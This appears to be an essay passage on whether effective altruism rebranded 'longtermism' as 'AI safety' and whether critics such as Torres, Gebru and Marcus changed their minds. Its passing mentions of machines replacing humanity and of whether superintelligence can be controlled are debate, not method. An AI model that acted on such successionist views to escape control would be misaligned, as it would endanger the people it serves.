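A longtermist and someone who cares only about people now alive would both fund "technical AI safety research", so a list of broad categories would not reveal the change that Barnes feared. Grants that make sense to only one of them would be more useful evidence. Gleiberman's list of organisations includes a project to build shelters against biological weapons. If such a shelter costs $20 million, holds 200 people, and has a 1% chance of being needed and working, it saves an expected two lives, at $10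 million each. Preventive malaria medicine saves a life for about $4,500, so for a donor who counts only the living, the shelter is more than 2,000 times worse. For a longtermist it could be a bargain, because those 200 people might be the ancestors of everyone who came later.

These figures are invented, but the method would work with real grants. A funder that stopped paying for shelters when it stopped saying "longtermism" probably changed its aims too. If it kept paying for them, "catastrophic risk" would poorly describe its reasons.

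Gleiberman examined the 2022 debate over whether to promote "longtermism" or "existential risk", and concluded that both promote exactly the same activities and that the leaders simply wanted whatever messaging worked. She quotes MacAskill's suggestion that the movement keep a "toolkit of memes" and choose from it to suit the listener. This is some of her best evidence that the movement chose its words for effect, although MacAskill was recommending only ideas "that we believe". Her conclusion also complicates the rebrand charge, because if the activities are the same under either name, people who want those activities get them either way. Only someone who cares about the reasons for the activities, or would choose different grants because of those reasons, can have lost anything.

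### When saying less is acceptable

Keeping a belief to yourself isn't always wrong, and in *Esoteric Altruism* (2023) the philosopher Jeff Sebo asks how far effective altruism requires it. The paper starts from the old objection to utilitarianism that people who try to do the most good may do less good than people who don't. A utilitarian might then have to persuade everyone to reject utilitarianism. Philosophers call a theory with this feature "esoteric".

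Sebo thinks utilitarians can accept that, because a moral theory can be true even if nobody should use it. But effective altruism is a practical project, and it fails if people shouldn't carry it out. He considers three ways it might be esoteric. Its members might have to reason so indirectly that the aim of doing the most good almost disappears from their work. They might also have to deceive other people systematically, or deceive themselves.

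The rebrand charge is about deceiving others. Sebo imagines that a few people could responsibly act on the idea of doing the most good, but that most would apply it badly and violate other people's rights. The responsible few might then do best to keep the idea secret, and perhaps even to reject it in public. He thinks this would be a serious problem, because many people consider deception wrong in itself, and a secret project risks exposure and has trouble recruiting.

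He doubts that effective altruism needs to go so far. Some information about AI and biology is dangerous to publish, and people could misuse longtermism by using a possible benefit to vast numbers of future people to excuse definite harm to people alive now. So he suggests that effective altruists promote longtermism only where they can put it in context, for instance by stressing that we must also respect rights. He finds this much discretion "common and appropriate". He hypothesizes that the movement is partly esoteric in all three ways and that this is not particularly troubling, but he says the question is empirical and stronger forms remain possible.

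This is a sensible defence of discretion about ideas that are dangerous in the wrong hands, but it doesn't cover keeping quiet about an idea because it is unpopular. When Yudkowsky wanted malaria nets to be the public face of the movement, he was worried that AI would put people off, not that they would misuse the idea. An organisation that stopped saying "longtermism" because the word did badly in surveys couldn't appeal to Sebo's argument either. His proposal would also require longtermists to say more than usual when they bring up the idea, whereas someone who leaves it out gives the listener no context.

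*You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises people who hold a view the public won't currently take seriously, and so say something weaker to prepare the public for it. Writing in Salon (2022), Torres suspected MacAskill of doing something similar with the milder definition of longtermism. This practice is more troubling than ordinary tact because the speaker is trying to lead listeners to a conclusion they haven't agreed to be led to.

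Sebo also imagines a club that looks at planets through telescopes but calls itself the string theory club, because string theory is supposed to lie at the foundation of astronomy. People who joined to talk about string theory might feel misled. This example may support the reframing more than he intended. An AI programme that calls itself "longtermist" is a bit like that club, since most of its staff may be testing models or drafting rules, and few need a theory about the far future to do that. If the club renamed itself after its telescopes, new members would have a better idea of what they were joining, even if the founders still cared most about string theory.

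### A test of deception

To apply Barnes's standard, that people should be open about their real reasons, to a particular audience, we can ask three questions:

1. What did the speaker tell the audience?
2. What else could the audience easily have found out?
3. Would the belief that the speaker left out have changed the audience's decision?

"Easily" should mean in a place where that audience would normally look. A donor can be expected to read the page with the donation button, but not an old thread on Felicifia. The third question is needed because everyone leaves things out. A charity doesn't deceive its donors by omitting how its director votes, unless that affects what happens to their money.

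Gleiberman documents a case that fits the test well. Jonas Vollmer helped to lead Raising for Effective Giving, which raised money for charities. When asked about the organisation in 2018, he said that it "prioritizes long-term future causes", but that it was "much easier to fundraise for poverty charities". Suppose a donor gave $1,000 to a malaria charity that year on the organisation's advice, having heard that the charity was an excellent way to help people.

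What the donor heard was true, and the money bought malaria nets. Vollmer's answer was public, but the donor would have had to know to look for it. So the case depends on the third question, and the answer to that depends on what the donor wanted. A donor who wanted to protect children from malaria would have given the same $1,000 after reading Vollmer's comment. But a donor who wanted to know where the money would do the most good has a real complaint, because the adviser had an answer to that question and instead recommended something donors would find easier to accept.

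The situation is different for a donor who cares only about people alive today and gives under the heading "global catastrophic risks" after reading that the money will help prevent disasters that could kill billions. This donor would also find the cause's old title on Giving What We Can's page, along with a warning to readers who care less about future people. That information could well change the decision, since malaria medicine might save more of the people this donor cares about. But the donor has it before giving, so nobody has been deceived.

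Without such a note, whether the donor was misled would depend on what the grants funded. If the money went to research on controlling AI systems, the donor would have paid for roughly what the heading described, whatever the grantmakers privately thought about the far future. If it went to the $20 million shelter, the donor could make a good case that they were misled, because they thought they were protecting their family and neighbours but had paid for underground shelter for 200 strangers.

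## Whether any critic changed their mind

If the new vocabulary worked as critics say it was meant to, it should have won somebody over, and if the rebrand charge worked as they hope, it should have put somebody off. Evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other. A critic could warm to "AI safety" without hearing the rebrand charge, and someone who never minded the word "longtermism" could turn against the field on learning that it had dropped the word.

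### What would count

To show that the new words won over a critic, we would need someone who dismissed the danger from AI in, say, 2022, accepted it in 2024, and said they changed their mind because they heard about "catastrophic risk" instead of "longtermism". Showing that the charge turned someone away would take a person who once thought well of the field, later thought badly of it, and gave the renaming as the reason.

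Dates can rule out causes that came after a critic changed their mind. But almost any change of mind between late 2022 and 2026 followed both FTX's collapse and ChatGPT's release, so the critic's own explanation is needed too. Few people like to admit that a label swayed them, so relying on their explanations will probably miss some real effects of the vocabulary.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has written the kind of account we would want from a critic, though he wasn't one. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he writes that until recently he had worried more about climate change than about AI killing everyone. Then Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and given up mathematical research to work on AI safety, asked him to join the advisory panel of a new institute. Gowers agreed, and decided it was time to think about the danger properly. He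 knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought much less about AI than about the climate.

He also calculated that if mathematicians could cut the chance of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average, counting only people now alive. His argument therefore didn't depend on longtermism, but he still used the blunt term "x-risk" throughout rather than the softer vocabulary. At that stage he had changed how much attention he gave the question but had not yet reached a verdict on it.

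### Torres left before FTX fell

Torres has changed sides twice and written about both changes. In about 2006 Torres read *The Singularity Is Near*, in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts that machines will surpass human intelligence. Torres recalled in November 2026 being horrified at first. Kurzweil had written elsewhere that a planet in our position had a better than even chance of surviving its new technologies, and Torres wondered whether people should develop them at all. But over time the book persuaded Torres that nobody could stop these technologies from being developed, and ten years later Torres was a research assistant on Kurzweil's sequel.

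Torres (2026) reports in *The Media Is Failing Us* having been an active member, from 2009 to 2019, of what Torres now calls the TESCREAL movement. Torres knew the field well before turning against it, and cites a 2023 survey that ranked Torres sixth among the most prolific contributors to the literature on existential risk.

The second change began in 2019, when a colleague at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk told Torres that "Effective Altruism is the devil". Torres strongly disagreed at first, but was "basically on board" a few months later. That was more than two years before FTX went bankrupt, so neither the scandal nor the reframing can have caused the change.

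In the same September 2026 essay, Torres lists reasons for hating effective altruism, starting with Bankman-Fried, then the manor house near Oxford and a publicity budget of up to $10 million for MacAskill's book. All of these became public in 2022 or later, so they may explain why Torres is still hostile, but they can't explain the change in 2019. Torres gives much less detail about that change than about the conversion to transhumanism.

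We also have only Torres's recollection of that conversation, written seven years later. But the Salon article accusing longtermists of "brand management" came out two months before FTX collapsed, which confirms that Torres was hostile by then. In this case, the hostility preceded the complaint about branding.

### Gebru and other sceptics about extinction

Gebru has hardly changed her mind. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), an interview published in November, she told the journalist Gil Durán that in 2015 she had asked Elon Musk why he worried so much about AI when climate change was surely the existential risk. Musk replied that climate change would not kill every single human being, but AI could. Gebru called the latest warnings "same old, same old, basically, with more money".

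She interprets them as a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the right men control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She said much the same in her 2023 public conversation with Torres. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, from October 2026, she called the claims of existential risk overblown and said that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", meaning that companies were getting the rules they wanted. She accused the companies of lobbying to police themselves so that nobody could hold them liable under existing laws.

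Part of her explanation is too flexible. She told Durán that OpenAI and Anthropic were playing up the danger because they were about to sell shares and wanted defence contracts, then that they were using the danger as an excuse not to sell shares. Either could be true of a particular company at a particular time. But if the companies' talk of extinction counts as self-serving whether or not they sell shares, a planned sale is no evidence of why they talk that way.

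Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, has a more mixed view. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, warned on television that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told viewers not to worry. He accepted that AI already does harm and poses many real risks, but thought "constant focus on absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made matters worse. He also defended Coxon against false stories about his career, and was glad Coxon had revealed what people inside the companies were thinking.

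Less than a month later, Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system, so many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace us. Marcus replied that the remark was terrifying and that Torres had "long warned" of this (quoted in Torres 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*).

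Marcus, a prominent critic, publicly credits Torres here, but for describing what powerful people want, and he was reacting to something Musk had said openly. He didn't say that anyone had rebranded, and his reply doesn't show that he had ever doubted Torres's warning. He can consistently believe that AI won't kill everyone by 2030 and that its richest backer has alarming hopes for it.

For other critics, we have a recent position but no earlier one to compare it with. *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026), published on the news site Zeteo, argued that the threat was real. The editor announced that Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, would reply as the sceptic. We therefore know Marx's position in September 2026, but not whether it had changed.

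### Wanting the same ban for different reasons

A critic who supports the movement's policies hasn't necessarily changed their mind. Torres is again the best test, having wanted to slow AI down before the movement changed its language. In August 2022, three months before FTX collapsed, Torres published an article in the Washington Post on how a superintelligence might destroy us. Tangermann, in *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction*, quotes its conclusion that "research on artificial intelligence must slow down, or even pause", and that governments should step in if researchers wouldn't do this themselves.

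That was seven months before the open letter that asked for a six-month pause. Torres's position later moved further in the same direction, and by 2025 Torres wanted a permanent ban.

Torres now backs the demand of Stop AI, a civil resistance group that wants governments to ban AGI permanently. Another new group, Evitable, wants to end the race to superintelligence. Its founder announced it in *ai is not inevitable*, telling readers that "you don't have to believe superintelligence is a real thing" to support it. Torres and both groups could sign the same petition to stop the race, though for different reasons.

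| Who | What they want | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A halt until somebody knows how to control superintelligence | It would kill everyone if built too soon, and they hope for a transhumanist future if it comes later |
| Torres | A permanent ban on superintelligence | Nobody will ever be able to control it, and if somebody could, posthumans would replace *Homo sapiens* |
| Stop AI | A permanent ban on AGI | To prevent extinction, mass job loss and many other problems |
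| Evitable | An end to the race to superintelligence | Countries shouldn't throw their whole weight behind AI companies, whether or not superintelligence is possible |

Torres, Yudkowsky and Soares all support a halt to superintelligence, but their reasons differ, so their agreement doesn't show that either side persuaded the other. If someone proved that a superintelligence would stay under control, Yudkowsky and Soares would have little reason to keep the halt. Torres would want it even more, because controlled superintelligence would bring about the posthuman future that Torres opposes.

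Torres doubts that such a proof will ever come. In Truthdig, Torres borrows an argument from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who calls permanent control of a system that keeps rewriting itself a "perpetual safety device" and compares it to a perpetual motion machine. Physicists rule out perpetual motion because it breaks well-tested laws, but Yampolskiy cites no such law against controlling software. It is still fair to ask people who think control is possible how they would keep it through every new version.

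Gebru and Torres wrote the TESCREAL paper together but disagree about superintelligence. Gebru tells reporters that "magical machine gods don't exist", while Torres thinks superintelligence is far off but would probably kill us. A critic can therefore accept the whole TESCREAL account of where AI safety came from and still not know whether to fear superintelligence.

In contrast to the reframing, Evitable's founder calls the situation dire and still invites people who reject the central premise, so a sceptic can join knowing exactly what the founder thinks. If some AI ethics critics did sign up, we couldn't credit softer vocabulary for it.

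### Three newcomers to the argument

Coxon's resignation also brought in writers who had mostly stayed out of the dispute. Venkatesh Rao had known the movement for almost 20 years, since he started his blog Ribbonfarm at about the time the rationalists began theirs. He shared readers and friends with them, and thought they regarded him as mostly harmless and easy to ignore. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026) wrote that this feeling used to be mutual, but that the movement had become "too big and consequential to safely ignore".

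Rao did change his mind about how much the movement matters, and he explains why. His account of his earlier view comes from memory, as Torres's does. Rao still doesn't accept the movement's basic ideas, although he thinks most of its stated aims are decent and that his friends in it have as much integrity as he does.

He objects to how its members handle doubt. He says they readily move from 80% confident to 60%, but find it much harder to ask whether their whole way of measuring value misses something that another culture or a practical trade might see. This is close to Crary's complaint about detached calculation. It is also somewhat overstated, since Nanda and MacAskill, for example, disagreed in public about whether concern for future people should motivate the work at all, which is one of the movement's most basic premises.

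Rao groups philanthropy, rationalism, longtermism, existential-risk research, AI safety and parts of the AI industry under one label, the "EA formation", and thinks arguing about who belongs to it is a waste of time. Rebranding from "longtermism" to "AI safety" would gain an organisation nothing with Rao, because he puts both in the same group. Like "TESCREAL", though, his label makes it easy to attribute the habits of some members to all of them.

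Josh Marshall, who founded the politics site Talking Points Memo, came to the subject with fewer fixed opinions. In a post there, *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, he recommended Marcus to his readers as a respected and knowledgeable sceptic. A few days later, on 17 September, he turned to effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism. He had been vaguely aware of the first two for some time but hadn't felt the need to learn more, because they didn't seem connected to much that he cared about. Then he read that Coxon had spent formative years among rationalists in London.

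Of the three, Marshall comes closest to someone the critics' case turned against the field. When he learned where many of the people warning about AI came from, he trusted them less. Their ideas bothered him, but he never suggests that they had hidden those ideas behind new words. His one joke about branding, in Talking Points Memo, is about the much older name "rationalism". He wonders how the rationalists got "exclusive branding rights" to it when philosophers such as Descartes had a prior claim. He also remained unsure how dangerous AI is, and admitted that he lacked the background to judge.

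Connor Williams thinks effective altruists are too close to the AI companies, but he shares their worry about AI. AI Frontiers, which published his essay in November 2026, has also published an attack by Dan Hendrycks on utilitarians at those companies. Hendrycks fears that they might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful AIs. He is an insider, since he leads the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 statement on extinction. He and Torres would disagree about a great deal, but they now make much the same accusation against some of the people building AI.

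### From names to money and power

In the autumn of 2026 most of these critics were writing about money and influence. Torres objected to the billions that Anthropic's share sale would bring to effective altruists, Williams to ties with the companies, and Rao to the movement's growing power. In June Gebru told Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, that AI research was "corporate-driven and sloppy" and that its funding should come from outside corporations and the military. In September Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are really telling investors how important their work is.

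Seymour's explanation fits a chief executive who is raising money, but it fits Coxon much less well, since he had just given up a job at one of the companies. Not everyone on the left accepts it, either. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation two days earlier, Futrelle (2026) drew the opposite lesson from recent reports of AI's destructive power and told readers to "be afraid, and regulate aggressively". Both articles were responding to the same few weeks of news, and neither based its argument on what the movement called itself.

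But money was part of the criticism from the start. Gebru attacked the movement's donors in 2022, and Politico traced their grants in 2023. The sums have grown, and two AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. This gave critics a more pressing subject than whether a grant-making team had changed its title, but it doesn't mean they had accepted the new one.

Torres has also kept arguing about names. About two weeks after attacking the term "AI safety", Torres (2026) objected to the term "AI successionism" in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*. The term refers to the view that machines are humanity's rightful heirs and should take over. Torres thinks the term hides a larger group, who want to become posthuman themselves and would also see our species replaced. Torres was criticizing writers such as Vox's Sigal Samuel, who used the term to describe people who would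 let humanity go extinct, rather than accusing the movement of renaming itself.

Torres also thinks that money explains less than other critics suppose. According to *The Media Is Failing Us*, the founders of the big AI companies wanted to bring about a utopia, and profit became important only after ChatGPT. If that is right, a critic who looks only at share sales will miss why the companies exist. Musk's remark about bootloaders supports Torres, since it is hard to see how Musk would have profited from making it.

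Inside the field, the supposedly attractive new name has begun to lose its appeal. Olvera writes that AI safety is becoming its own movement, with its own training programmes and many recruits who never cared about effective altruism. Yet many of the people she knows who work on computer chips, cybersecurity or export controls would rather not be called "AI safety".

She suspects that some of the most outspoken people privately think extinction is less likely than they say, and express certainty to make people act. She says much of the field finds this dishonest. Her suspicion is nearly the opposite of the rebrand charge, because these speakers would be exaggerating their fears instead of softening them. Her account suggests that if the field's reputation is driving anyone away from the label, the talk of doom is a bigger cause than any euphemism.

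### Why polls can't settle it

Polls find wide public concern about AI, and people on several sides cite them. Evitable's founder takes comfort from polls in which most people don't want superintelligence, but says people don't realise how bad the situation is. So even someone who welcomes the polls doesn't treat them as proof that the public has accepted the case for catastrophic risk.

Polls of American adults are even less useful for finding out whether critics have changed their minds. Suppose 500 of the country's roughly 260 million adults have published serious criticism of AI safety. That is one critic for every 520,000 adults, so a pollster who questions 1,000 adults at a time would need about 520 polls, on average, to reach one critic.

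Even if a pollster found these critics, the usual questions wouldn't separate them from the people they criticise. Gebru, Torres, Marcus and Yudkowsky could all say they were "very" worried about AI, though they disagree about nearly everything else in this dispute. A rise in concern wouldn't show that the new vocabulary had worked either, since people might be worried about their jobs or about what they had seen on the news.

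The British survey in which "AI safety" scored well above "longtermism" comes closer, because it at least tested the words. But it measured how ordinary people rated an idea from a short description, and a critic who has spent five years reading about the movement already associates much more with those words.

An experiment on people who already know the field could give better evidence. A researcher might recruit 300 academics who have published on the harms of AI and randomly assign them to three equal groups. All three would read the same description of a grant programme, under the heading "longtermism" for the first group and "global catastrophic risks" for the other two. The third group would also see a note that the programme had used the heading "longtermism" until 2023. Everyone would then rate their trust in the programme from 1 to 7. Because the groups were random, a clear difference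 between their ratings would come from the heading or the note.

If the average scores were 3.0 for the old heading, 3.4 for the new one and 2.6 for the new one with the note, the new heading would have gained 0.4 points with critics who didn't know about the change, and telling them about it would have lowered the score by 0.8. A funder whose critics were bound to find out would have done better to keep the old name. If instead the note made no difference, the rebrand charge would be doing the field little harm, at least among academics.

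A rating taken five minutes after reading a paragraph doesn't show that someone has changed their mind, so the researcher would also need to follow real critics for several years, choosing them by what they had published before November 2022. A critic who came round to AI safety in 2024 may never have announced it, and may just have stopped writing about the subject. The critics easiest to find in 2026 are the ones who are still angry, so any comparison that starts with them, including this one of Torres, Gebru and Marcus, will tend to make critics look more stubborn than they are.
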